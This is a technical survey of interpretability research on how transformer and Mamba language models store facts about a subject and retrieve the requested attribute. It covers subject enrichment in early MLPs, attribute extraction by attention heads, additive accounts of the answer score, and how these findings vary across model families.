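According to Geva and colleagues, the vector at the subject's last token builds up over many layers, which would explain why the last position reads it late. In "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" starts as a representation of one common word. It gains facts about the company layer by layer, and by the time the last position reads it, it holds many attributes besides the owner. Geva and colleagues attribute most of this build-up, called subject enrichment, to the MLPs in the early layers.

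### Counting related words

The first evidence comes from vocabulary projection. In layer 40 of GPT-2, the top words at the last token of "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In layer 22 of GPT-J, "Joe Montana" gives "NFL" and "quarterback", and "Chromecast" gives "HDMI" and "Google". The words become more specific in later layers. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's list begins with "Jr", "Sr" and "era" in layer 25, but by layer 35 it begins with "Hockey" and includes several professional teams.

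To measure this over more than a thousand subjects, they defined the attributes rate. For each subject $s$, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a search algorithm and kept those that contained the subject's exact name, or had it in a title (58 on average for the GPT-2 prompts). They split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and very short tokens. This left a set $A_s$ of about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 and 1,070 for GPT-J. If $T$ is the set of the 50 top words in the projection of a vector, then

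$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|} \times 100\%$$

About 2% of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would be in $A_s$. At the subject's last token, the rate rises through the layers to nearly 50%, or about 25 of the 50 words. In the middle and upper layers, this rate is much higher than at the subject's first token, the token after the subject or the last position.

Little of this is present at the start. The average of the subject tokens' starting vectors has a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Using only the highest-scoring token in each name raises the rates to 19.3% and 28.6%, which is unsurprising because some names contain a token that is informative on its own, such as "iPod" in "iPod Classic".

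### What the count misses

A high attributes rate is weaker evidence of stored facts than it may seem, because a word counts if it appears in any of the retrieved paragraphs, whatever its connection to the subject. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A vector that encoded only "South-East Asian politician" would probably score well.

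The rate also doesn't depend on whether the list contains the attribute the prompt asks for. Geva and colleagues found that when attention delivers the correct attribute to the last position, that attribute's average rank in the projection of the subject's vector is 999.5. This is within the top 2% of the vocabulary but far outside the 50 words the metric counts. A few very poor ranks could account for much of the average, though.

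The projection works poorly in early layers, which could also account for part of the rise. They acknowledge this but think it can't explain the whole trend, because the rate still increases in the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate.

A further experiment suggests that recall depends on what the intermediate layers add to the subject's vectors. When attention in later layers was given the subject's vectors from an early layer instead of the current ones, it produced the correct attribute at the last position up to 50% less often.

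### Which layers add the words?

Attention knockout can't separate the contributions of attention and the MLPs at a single position, so Geva and colleagues used a second method, sublayer knockout. They set the output of either attention or the MLPs to zero at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Zeroing the early MLPs reduced the rate by about 88% of its original value on average, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

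Setting ten MLP outputs to zero is a severe intervention, so some of the 88% may be general damage. They also inspect what the MLPs write, which is more direct. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, which can also be projected to words. For "Beats Music", a strongly weighted vector in layer 20 promotes "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud". For the composer Leonard Bernstein, one in layer 4 promotes "violin", "opera" and "composer". For Mark Walters, an English footballer, one in layer 10 promotes "midfielder" and "striker", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which belong to other sports, so it looks more like a general sports vector than a fact about Walters. They picked these examples by hand.

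### How do early layers look up an athlete's sport?

Stronger evidence would trace a particular fact through the early layers. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues attempted this in *Fact Finding* (2023), using the open model Pythia 2.8B. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with a solved example about the golfer Tiger Woods and then asked for the athlete's sport.

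They found that attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the subject's name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a vector from which the sport can be read. Finally, attention heads in the middle and later layers carry the sport to the last position in the prompt.

The second post in Google DeepMind's series found that one head in layer 16 was especially important for retrieving an athlete's sport. The team built a linear classifier for the three sports from that head's weights and the output matrix, then applied it to the vector at the last token of the athlete's name. The classifier chose the right sport for 98% of the athletes at layer 16 and for about 90% already at layer 6. This is better evidence than the attributes rate because it concerns one specific fact and the classifier reads the vector much as the model's head does.

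The team then simplified the model by removing the text before the name and replacing the output of all attention from layer 2 onwards with its average. The classifier still got 85% right at layer 6, so the MLPs must have done nearly all of the remaining computation. But removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 severely hurt performance, even though the sport was still hard to read from the vector after those layers.

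The project stalled at the next step, which was to explain how the neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 perform the lookup. The difficulty is that names combine in ways that simple addition can't handle. Suppose a neuron's input $f$ is the sum of a contribution from the first name and one from the surname. Then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

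If the neuron responds to the two basketball players on the left, it must also respond to at least one of the made-up names on the right.

In the third post, Google DeepMind tested two explanations. In the simpler one, each neuron detects certain combinations of first name and surname and directly writes every fact about the athlete. Three results counted against it:

- Cutting the connections between the MLPs damaged performance, so the layers build on each other's results.
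- The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Neurons that mattered for one fact generally didn't matter for the others.
- The team measured how much more strongly a neuron responds to a full name than its parts would predict. For "Michael Jordan", this excess is the response to the full name, minus the average response to other Jordans, minus the average response to other Michaels, plus the average response to unrelated names. It is zero for simple addition ($2 - 1 - 1 + 0$) and positive for a neuron that responds only to the combination ($1 - 0 - 0 + 0$). The neurons that write directly to the layer-16 head produced a median of only 23% of the total excess themselves. Earlier neurons had already computed much of the combination.

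The other explanation was that the first of these MLPs scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later ones look up. This scrambling should work equally well for any name and give no information about the sport. But a classifier trained to predict the sport from the vectors after each layer improved gradually rather than suddenly, and even the earliest MLPs produced longer vectors for known names than for unknown ones. The MLPs still broke up the additive structure of names more than MLPs with shuffled weights did, so a weaker version of this explanation may be right.

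After six to seven person-months, Nanda and colleagues gave up on a neuron-level explanation. They suspect there may be no simple structure to find. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help predict George Brett's, so the layers may amount to a large lookup table. They also had only 1,500 facts to explain five layers of about 10,000 neurons each. Nanda later described the results as fairly negative, but still counted the analysis of the three stages among the most trustworthy studies of factual recall.

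Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) builds the lookup instead of decoding it. Its MLPs compare an input with stored keys and return a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the input. This shows that an MLP can store facts very efficiently, but not that trained models store them this way.

### Does attention do this work in some models?

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested the MLP account on 17 models: five GPT models, three from Meta's LLaMA family, five from Alibaba's Qwen family, and four DeepSeek models, which are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further. They ran three tests at the subject's last token in each model, using 100 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly.

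The restoration test is causal tracing, applied separately to attention outputs and MLP outputs. In GPT-2 XL (the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2) and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the early MLPs had the largest effects. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, early attention had large effects too.

In the severing test, they restored the vector at the subject's last token but held one component's output at its noisy value. If the answer depends on that component, the answer's probability should recover less. They severed the layers in which each component's effect was most concentrated:

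| Model | Recovery lost when attention is severed | Recovery lost when the MLP is severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

In the severing test, the MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models. Attention matters least in the two models where restoration had suggested it was important. Choe and colleagues conclude that severing is a poor test of attention, because information can take another path when they corrupt one layer.

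They therefore added a sublayer knockout like that of Geva and colleagues, over five consecutive layers. Their version of the attributes rate also counts a word if another language model rates it as similar enough to a word in the Wikipedia set. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since "art" and "painting" count as similar but "movie" and "cinema" fall just short. Cancelling early attention now caused a large drop in the two Qwen-based models, while cancelling early MLPs caused the large drop in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. They conclude that Qwen-based models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention.

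The split between families isn't clean. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the knockout also pointed to early attention. In GPT-2 Large, early attention contributed in the restoration test, and one of the DeepSeek models based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. No cause was found for the split, and none of MLP size, number of heads, attention type, tokenizer or vocabulary size predicted which models depend on early attention.

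### Storing a fact or assembling a name

A model can depend on early attention without storing any facts there. Most subjects have several tokens, and only attention can carry information from the earlier ones to the last. If attention in Qwen assembles the name and the MLPs look up the facts, that would explain all three of Choe and colleagues' results without assuming that the severing test is faulty. Restoring attention's output brings back the clean name, which later MLPs can look up. In the severing test, the restored vector may already contain the name, so corrupting attention has little effect, while corrupting the MLPs prevents the lookup. Cancelling early attention leaves the MLPs with only the last token of the name, so the rate falls.

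Pythia is a precedent, since its MLPs supplied the sport but removing its first two attention layers still ruined the lookup. Studies of ordinary words split into several tokens have found the same division of labour between attention and MLPs. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) examined 5,571 two-token words in Llama2-7B. The second token attended strongly to the first in layers 2 and 3 and much less afterwards, and the MLPs then appeared to retrieve the meaning of the whole word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching and found that attention passes on a signal from the earlier tokens, which the MLP combines with the last token. This held in twelve models from eight families.

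They also found that the number of layers involved depends on how a model encodes position. The process takes five to ten layers in models that learn a vector for each position, such as GPT-2, and one to five in models with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position. A five-layer knockout might therefore stop the whole process in a rotary model but only part of it in GPT-2. This can't be the full explanation for Qwen, however, because the LLaMA models also use rotary encoding.

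The best evidence that attention does more than assemble names is a control experiment by Choe and colleagues. They repeated the restoration test on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which leave no name to assemble, and early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT models. This rules out name assembly as the only explanation, but it doesn't establish that attention stores facts. A head can also read from its own position. When it does, restoring its output puts back a clean copy of the subject's identity, which the noise had damaged, and the MLPs could look up the facts from that copy.

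*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) found that attention can store associations without MLPs. In the small models of *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), attention parameters could replace MLP parameters while accuracy stayed close to 100%. These results don't show how a large model trained on ordinary text divides storage between attention and MLPs.

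Researchers have studied this division by freezing one component during training. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to memorise passages that recurred once in every 10,000 training examples. With its attention heads frozen, the model still memorised about 80% as many tokens as when all its weights could change. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) likewise found that freezing the MLPs harmed memorisation most, though trained attention also made a smaller contribution. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that, in one-layer models with frozen attention, the MLP memorised new sequences better when attention's outputs made them easier to tell apart. This suggests that trained attention may improve memorisation by giving the MLP a distinctive input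 to look up.

None of these experiments used Qwen. *ACE* (2025) studied Qwen3-8B, a newer model, and describes attention as activating progressively deeper MLP layers during recall. This description also fits assembly better than storage, but it rests on importance scores, which are weaker evidence than an intervention.

Name assembly is the more likely explanation for most of the effect in Qwen. The single-token result is the main reason to doubt this.

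### Would editing the facts settle it?

Choe and colleagues recommend that methods for editing Qwen's facts should target attention more, but a successful edit there would be poor evidence that early attention stored the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to each layer. They then used ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a fact in a single MLP, to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact that another layer supplies.

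How well an edit lasts may be more informative. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B. When they changed only the MLPs that appeared to perform the lookup, the old answers were harder to bring back than after edits placed by causal tracing. This was true both when they used multiple-choice questions and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts. The result supports the MLP account in those models, but the study didn't include Qwen.

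A more direct test would separate what attention delivers from what the MLPs compute from it. It would use two people with the same surname but different professions, such as the economist Adam Smith and the actor Will Smith. A researcher would run Qwen on a prompt about Will Smith's profession, but replace the early attention outputs at "Smith" with those from a run about Adam Smith. The researcher would do this once with the MLP outputs at "Smith" fixed at their original values, and once with the MLPs recomputing them. If the answer changes to "economist" even with the MLP outputs fixed, attention has delivered the profession, but if it changes only when the MLPs recompute, attention has delivered the name.

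The test would need many pairs, because a distinctive first name can suggest a profession by itself. It could also use pairs of single-token subjects, where there is no name to assemble. If the answer for these subjects followed the replaced attention outputs with the MLPs fixed, that would be good evidence that Qwen's early attention stores facts.

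## How is the right attribute picked out?

The vector at "Music" holds many facts about Beats Music by the time the last position reads it, but the model has to answer with only one. According to Geva and colleagues, attention heads in the upper layers usually select the fact. They read from the subject and write the requested attribute to the last position, a step called attribute extraction. *Summing Up the Facts* gives a different account, in which many parts of the model each raise the scores of several answers that are at least partly right, and the right answer scores highest because all of these parts raise it.

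### Counting extractions

Geva and colleagues took the vector, or update, that each layer's attention adds at the last position, projected it to words and compared the top word with the model's final answer. If $a_N^{\ell}$ is the update to the last position $N$ in layer $\ell$, and $E$ is the output matrix, then layer $\ell$ has an extraction event when

$$\arg\max_w \,(E\,a_N^{\ell})_w = \text{the model's final answer}$$

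For "Beats Music is owned by", the update alone would have to rank "Apple" first in the vocabulary. This is a strict test, since an update that ranks "Apple" second to "iPod" doesn't count, however much it helps the right answer.

Attention had an extraction event in at least one layer on 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, with an average of about two layers per prompt. These events occur in the same layers where blocking attention to the subject harms the prediction most. The MLPs at the last position had events on fewer prompts, 31.3% in GPT-2 and 41% in GPT-J.

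Some of the MLP events may only repeat what attention has already extracted. For GPT-2, Geva and colleagues report that an MLP extracted the attribute after attention had done so in 17.4% of examples, and that only an MLP extracted it in another 10.2%. *Paths Not Taken* avoids counting repeats by recording only the first layer whose top word matches the answer. By this stricter count, attention in layer 15 stood out when Llama-3.2-3B answered English prompts.

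The model also answered the prompts without any event correctly. About 22% of prompts had no event in either attention or the MLPs if the 10.2% is a share of all prompts, or about 29% if it is a share of only the prompts with an MLP event. So on at least a fifth of prompts, no single update had the answer on top, and the answer must have emerged from adding several updates together.

### What does the last position need to read?

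Geva and colleagues repeated the count while using attention knockout to limit what the last position could read:

| What the last position can read | Prompts with an event, GPT-2 | Prompts with an event, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Everything except the subject's last token | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| Everything except itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
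| Only the subject (all relation tokens blocked) | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the subject and itself | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Only the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Only the subject's last token | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| Only itself | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| Only the first token of the prompt | 0% | 0% |

Blocking the subject does clearly more damage than blocking the relation tokens in GPT-J, but only slightly more in GPT-2. When the last position can read only itself and the subject's last token, GPT-2 keeps about two thirds of its original rate, and letting that position read the rest of the name doesn't help. GPT-J keeps less than half, and access to the whole name raises its rate from 34.8% to 44.4%. The idea that one token holds everything the model needs about the subject therefore fits GPT-2 better than GPT-J.

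With the subject blocked, attention still extracts the answer on about 30% of prompts. The rate falls to zero when only the first token is readable, so 30% is not the lowest value the measure can take. Some of the remainder may be leakage, meaning that the last position got the information in layers outside the block. The last position may also have read facts about the subject from the relation tokens. For example, *Summing Up the Facts* found a head in layer 26 of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia that attended only to the relation tokens, yet promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport.

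Other cases may simply be lucky guesses. A layer that promotes "French" after any question about someone's mother tongue will sometimes be right.

So the subject doesn't supply the answer in every prompt. Blocking the subject removes extraction from at least 38 of every 100 prompts in GPT-2, a little over half of the 68 that had it. The number of extraction events per prompt falls more steeply, from 2.15 to 0.51 in GPT-2 and from 1.9 to 0.3 in GPT-J, so most events seem to need a direct reading of the subject.

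### Is attention selecting or copying?

The right attribute ranks only about 1,000th on average in the projection of a vector like the one at "Music", so attention can't just copy the top word. It has to raise the right attribute, in this case "Apple", to first place.

Attention also needs the subject's enriched vectors. The extraction rate falls by up to 50% when it reads the subject's early vectors instead. The rate fell less when Geva and colleagues used early vectors at the other positions. Most of the gain at those positions came from the first layer, with the extraction rate rising from 0.05 with their starting vectors to 0.59 with their vectors from layer 1. The relation tokens' vectors are therefore usable at a much earlier layer than the subject's.

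These results are evidence against simple copying, but they don't establish that the relation selects the attribute. "Apple" may rank poorly only because the vector at "Music" stores it in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode. A head with fixed weights could convert it into the right form regardless of the relation in the prompt. That head would then promote "Apple" just as strongly after "Beats Music was founded in", and the choice between the owner and the date would have to happen somewhere else. Researchers have to look at individual heads to settle this.

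### Facts in the weights of attention heads

The product of a head's value and output matrices, $W_{VO}$, turns a vector that the head reads into the vector that it writes. Researchers can therefore read off what a head would do with a given token without running the model. They take the token's starting vector, multiply it by $W_{VO}$ and project the result to words. For all tokens at once, in a model like GPT-2 that uses the same matrix $E$ for its starting vectors and its output, this gives

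$$G = E\,W_{VO}\,E^{\top}$$

The row of $G$ for "iPod" contains a score for every word in the vocabulary, which measures how strongly the head promotes that word when it attends to "iPod". For one head in layer 37 of GPT-2, the highest-scoring words in this row include "Macintosh", "Mac" and "Apple".

For each extraction event, Geva and colleagues checked whether the attribute was among the top ten words in the row of any of the subject's tokens. This was true of at least one head for 30.2% of events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these subject-attribute pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the attribute on at least a tenth of the prompts. Their strongest pairs included hundreds of associations, such as Finland with Finnish and Korea with Seoul.

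Some of these pairs are guesses based on names rather than facts about the subject. For Philippus van Limborch, a head in layer 44 links "van" to "Amsterdam", as it would for anyone with "van" in their name. One of the seven frequent heads links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "oglu" to "Turkish".

The percentages could be too high, because ten places per token make a generous test, or too low, because in a real run these heads take enriched vectors as input, not starting vectors. *Summing Up the Facts* applied the heads of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia to enriched vectors and found a head in layer 21 that gives "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer. The same head gives "fight" for the Colosseum, so it doesn't correspond neatly to the relation "plays the sport of".

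*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) extended this method to 20 relations in six models and tested whether the heads it finds matter. For each relation, Elhelo and Geva scored a head by the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, in which the head's weights rank the second word near the top of the first word's row. They then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, this reduced accuracy on capital cities from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Tasks that used other relations were unaffected. The drops were often smaller in the Llama 3.1 models, but for nine of eleven relations they still exceeded those in the comparison tests.

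This is good evidence that some heads apply a relation such as "capital of", but it is weaker for individual facts like who owns Beats Music. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the score computed from a head's weights correlated with the head's actual output at 0.85 for countries and capitals, but at less than 0.5 for products and the companies that make them. The method also doesn't use the query and key matrices, so it can't be used to predict when a head will attend to the subject.

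Attention may not always finish the extraction. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traced how GPT-2 small recalls capital cities and found two heads, in layers 9 and 10, that carry the country's name to the last position. The name becomes visible there in layer 9, and the capital overtakes it in layer 10. One of the heads does part of the conversion from country to capital, and other components do the rest. An attention update could therefore be essential to the answer without counting as an extraction event.

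### Could the answer be a sum?

*Summing Up the Facts* studied 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, mostly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Its main method is direct logit attribution. The residual stream is a sum, so apart from a rescaling at the end, a word's final score is also a sum, with one term for each head and MLP. A head's term can be split further according to the tokens it read from. This made it possible to sort the heads by where their support for the right answer comes from:

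- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of it from the subject as from the relation tokens. They promote facts about the subject, often whatever the prompt asks. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still promote "basketball".
- Relation heads get more than ten times as much of it from the relation tokens. They promote many answers of the right type, such as a long list of countries, and hardly distinguish between subjects.
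- Mixed heads fall in between and use both sources.

The MLPs at the last position behave like relation heads. For the Eiffel Tower's country, their top words include Niger, Georgia and Zimbabwe, and they don't favour France. The three types of head also appear in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and in GPT-J, so the choice of model can't explain why this account differs from that of Geva and colleagues. The cut-off of ten is somewhat arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges.

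A mixed head in layer 22 illustrates the sum. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the head adds 1.08 to the score of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball" from the relation tokens, which puts the wrong word slightly ahead. From the subject, it adds 0.40 to "basketball". The head's total contribution is 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games", so the right word ends up ahead.

Across all prompts, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, excluding several components that lowered it. The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution to the final scores, keeping the input to later layers unchanged so that those layers couldn't compensate. On prompts asking for a landmark's country, the model's loss rose by 250% without the subject heads and by 710% without the relation heads. The model needs relation heads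 to answer correctly about the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum, even though these heads' output barely differs between the two. For athletes' sports, removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17%, probably because mixed heads supply most of the information about the athlete.

The invented scores below show how this could work for "Beats Music is owned by":

| Source | Apple | headphones | Google |
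|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Relation heads | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The subject heads score "headphones" highest, while the relation heads and MLPs score "Google" highest. "Apple" comes first only in the mixed heads, but it has the highest total because every row adds to its score. With only these three candidates, the softmax would give "Apple" 65%, "Google" 24% and "headphones" 11%. Without the subject heads, "Google" would lead by 3.7 to 3.5, and without the relation heads and MLPs, "headphones" would lead by 3.1 to 2.8.

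If the model works like this, half-right answers should also score well, and they do. When asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, Pythia ranks "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. "Paris" is weak evidence because it is so closely related to "France". A better example is the prompt "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of", where "computer science" ranks fourteenth in the entire vocabulary even though it can't complete the sentence.

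### Where do the two accounts part?

Both accounts predict the knockout results. Blocking the subject removes the information that distinguishes Apple from Google, and blocking the relation removes the information that the answer should be a company. Both also predict heads whose weights link subjects to attributes. The additive account more easily explains the prompts with no extraction event, since it doesn't require the answer to be the top token in any single update. It also explains why some events survive when either the subject or the relation is blocked, because the components that read the other one still raise the answer's score.

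They disagree about how the relation influences the answer. Ignoring the components that mix the two sources, the score of a word $w$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$ is roughly

$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_h \alpha_h(r)\, f_h(s,w) + g(r,w)$$

Here $\alpha_h(r)$ is the weight head $h$ gives the subject, $f_h(s,w)$ is the support for $w$ that it extracts from the subject, and $g(r,w)$ is what the relation contributes by itself. In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation works mainly through $\alpha_h(r)$. The last position already holds the relation, so it can give more weight to the heads that extract the right kind of attribute. In the additive account, $\alpha_h$ hardly depends on the relation, which selects the attribute mainly through $g(r,w)$.

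A purely additive model can't answer every question. Albert Einstein was born in Germany and died in the United States. Suppose someone else was born in the United States and died in Germany. Let $d$ be the amount by which the subject favours "Germany" over "the United States", and let $g_{\text{born}}$ and $g_{\text{died}}$ be the same for each relation. To get both countries right for Einstein, the model needs

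$$d_{\text{Einstein}} + g_{\text{born}} > 0 > d_{\text{Einstein}} + g_{\text{died}}$$

so $g_{\text{born}}$ must be larger than $g_{\text{died}}$. For the other person, the inequalities are reversed and $g_{\text{died}}$ must be larger. A model that answers all four questions correctly must therefore let the relation affect what it takes from the subject. The prompts in *Summing Up the Facts* seldom require this. They mostly ask for things like an athlete's sport or a landmark's country, of which each subject has only one, so a sum is enough.

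Even on these prompts, the paper found a few heads that attend more to the subject when the relation is relevant. One in layer 17 attends more to Michael Jordan when the prompt asks for a country or a city. But these heads were all connected with countries, and the paper describes them as relatively unimportant.

Newer models seem to rely on this much more. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied four models with seven to eight billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They changed either the relation or the year and measured how each layer's attention to the subject's last token was split among its heads. In every layer of all four models, changing the relation altered this split more than changing the year did. Some difference is expected because a new relation can also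 change the prompt's final token, from which the heads compute their queries.

Their next experiment is more convincing. They selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation, then removed only what those heads carried from the subject's last token to the last position. On prompts they hadn't used to choose the heads, this changed the model's top answer 52 to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Removing contributions of similar size from random heads in the same layers changed it only 8 to 12% of the time. So in these models, the heads whose attention to the subject varies most with the relation are also important to the answer.

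*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* provides weaker evidence in the same direction. It trained classifiers to tell five relations apart from what attention heads write at the last position before the answer, in three Llama models and one Qwen model. The classifiers were about 90% accurate with the heads' full outputs and about 65% accurate with only what the heads had read from the last token of the subject. Guessing would give 20%, so the part read from the subject does reflect the relation. However, the classifiers may be partly inferring the relation from the subject alone, since a film is more likely to appear in a question about a director than about a capital. The gap between 65% and 90% suggests that the last position also gets much of its information about the relation from elsewhere, as it would under the additive account.

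Selection and addition can also work together in the same model. Niwa and colleagues found that the year affects the answer both through the subject's vector and through the last position's own attention to the year. They opened one route at a time and measured how much each raised the right answer's score relative to a rival answer from another year. In three of the four models, the sum of the two gains was within 5% of the gain with both routes open. In the fourth, it was 7% lower.

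## Does the same route appear in other models and other prompts?

Most of the evidence for subject enrichment followed by attribute extraction comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J completing short English sentences from memory. Later studies found that newer transformers, and even models without attention, also depend on reading information from the subject late in the computation. The route varies more with the prompt than with the model. If the text already contains an answer, or the model can continue it as a stock phrase, the information takes a different route or arrives at a different depth.

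### Newer transformers

Endy and colleagues repeated the knockout on three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. In all five, blocking the last position's attention to the subject did the most damage in the late-intermediate layers, as in GPT-2.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used activation patching to study what happens at the subject itself in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They tested 2,000 CounterFact prompts that each model answered correctly. They froze the subject's vectors at one layer, so that all later layers received the same vectors, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the correct answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the subject's vectors can therefore contain what the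 model needs from them to answer "German" quite early in the model.

The later positions still seem to need to read the subject's vectors after that point. When Hochman and colleagues replaced those vectors from then on with another subject's, both models lost the right answer on more than 99% of prompts. But the finished vectors alone were often not enough. When the earlier layers had processed a different subject, supplying the right subject's finished vectors failed to produce the right answer on 44.5% of prompts in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues infer that the model also uses earlier versions of the subject's vectors, but the wrong subject's early vectors may instead have already passed wrong information to later positions.

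They also searched for small sets of layers that could process the subject well enough on their own. For more than 80% of prompts, they found a second, different set that usually ended much deeper, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. It isn't clear that the models use these backup routes in a normal run. The split between attention and MLPs can also vary, since Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention in most Qwen models.

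### Can information be blocked in a model without attention?

Mamba has no attention edges. Each of its layers carries information forward in a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every token:

$$z_t = A_t z_{t-1} + B_t c_t, \qquad s_t = C_t z_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the input at token $t$, $z_t$ is the state and $s_t$ is what the layer reads from it. The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ what the layer adds, and $C_t$ what it reads. Expanding the equation gives the part of the reading at token $q$ that comes from an earlier token $k$:

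$$C_q\, A_q A_{q-1} \cdots A_{k+1}\, B_k\, c_k$$

This term plays the same role as an attention edge. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried to block the edge in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba by subtracting the term, but the model could often still use the blocked token. This is because an earlier step in the layer, a convolution, mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. In "Beats Music is owned by", the input at "is" therefore already contains some information from "Music". Subtracting the term for "Music" leaves that information in place, and a non-linear function after the convolution makes it hard to calculate and remove.

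They instead used a less selective block, which stops a token from informing any later token. In ten consecutive layers, they replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. On 700 facts, blocking the tokens outside the subject in early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%. Blocking the subject produced two dips in that probability, one in the earliest layers, where the model probably assembles the name, and another in layers 43 to 48 of 64.

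The order is the same as in GPT-2, with the relation before the subject. But this block also changes what the tokens in between pass on, so it can't show that the last position reads the subject directly. Activation patching shows the depth more clearly. Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped the subject for another, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan, and restored one original vector at a time. At the last position, restoring a vector from any layer up to 46 had almost no effect, while restoring one from a later layer brought the answer back almost completely.

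Endy and colleagues returned to the narrower block, setting single entries to zero in a matrix of the terms for all pairs of tokens. They tested both generations of Mamba and the seven-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba. Blocking the subject's entries for the last position in late-intermediate layers caused a notable drop in all of these models.

They then tested which parts of the state carry this information. The state consists of many features, which fade at different speeds as new tokens arrive. A feature that keeps 90% of its value at each token still has 59% of it after five tokens, whereas one that keeps 30% has 0.2%. Blocking only the slowest-fading third had nearly the same effect as blocking all the features, while blocking the fastest-fading third had little or no effect. This pattern would be expected if the drop comes from lost information about an earlier word.

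Other parts of the GPT-2 pattern were missing. The Mamba models depended little on the first token of the prompt, and they depended on the relation tokens only in later layers. The lack of early dependence on relation tokens may partly be an artefact of the method. These tokens are often among the three just before the last position, so the convolution can carry their information forward even when their matrix entries are zero. This could hide an early dip like the one Sen Sharma and colleagues found with their broader block.

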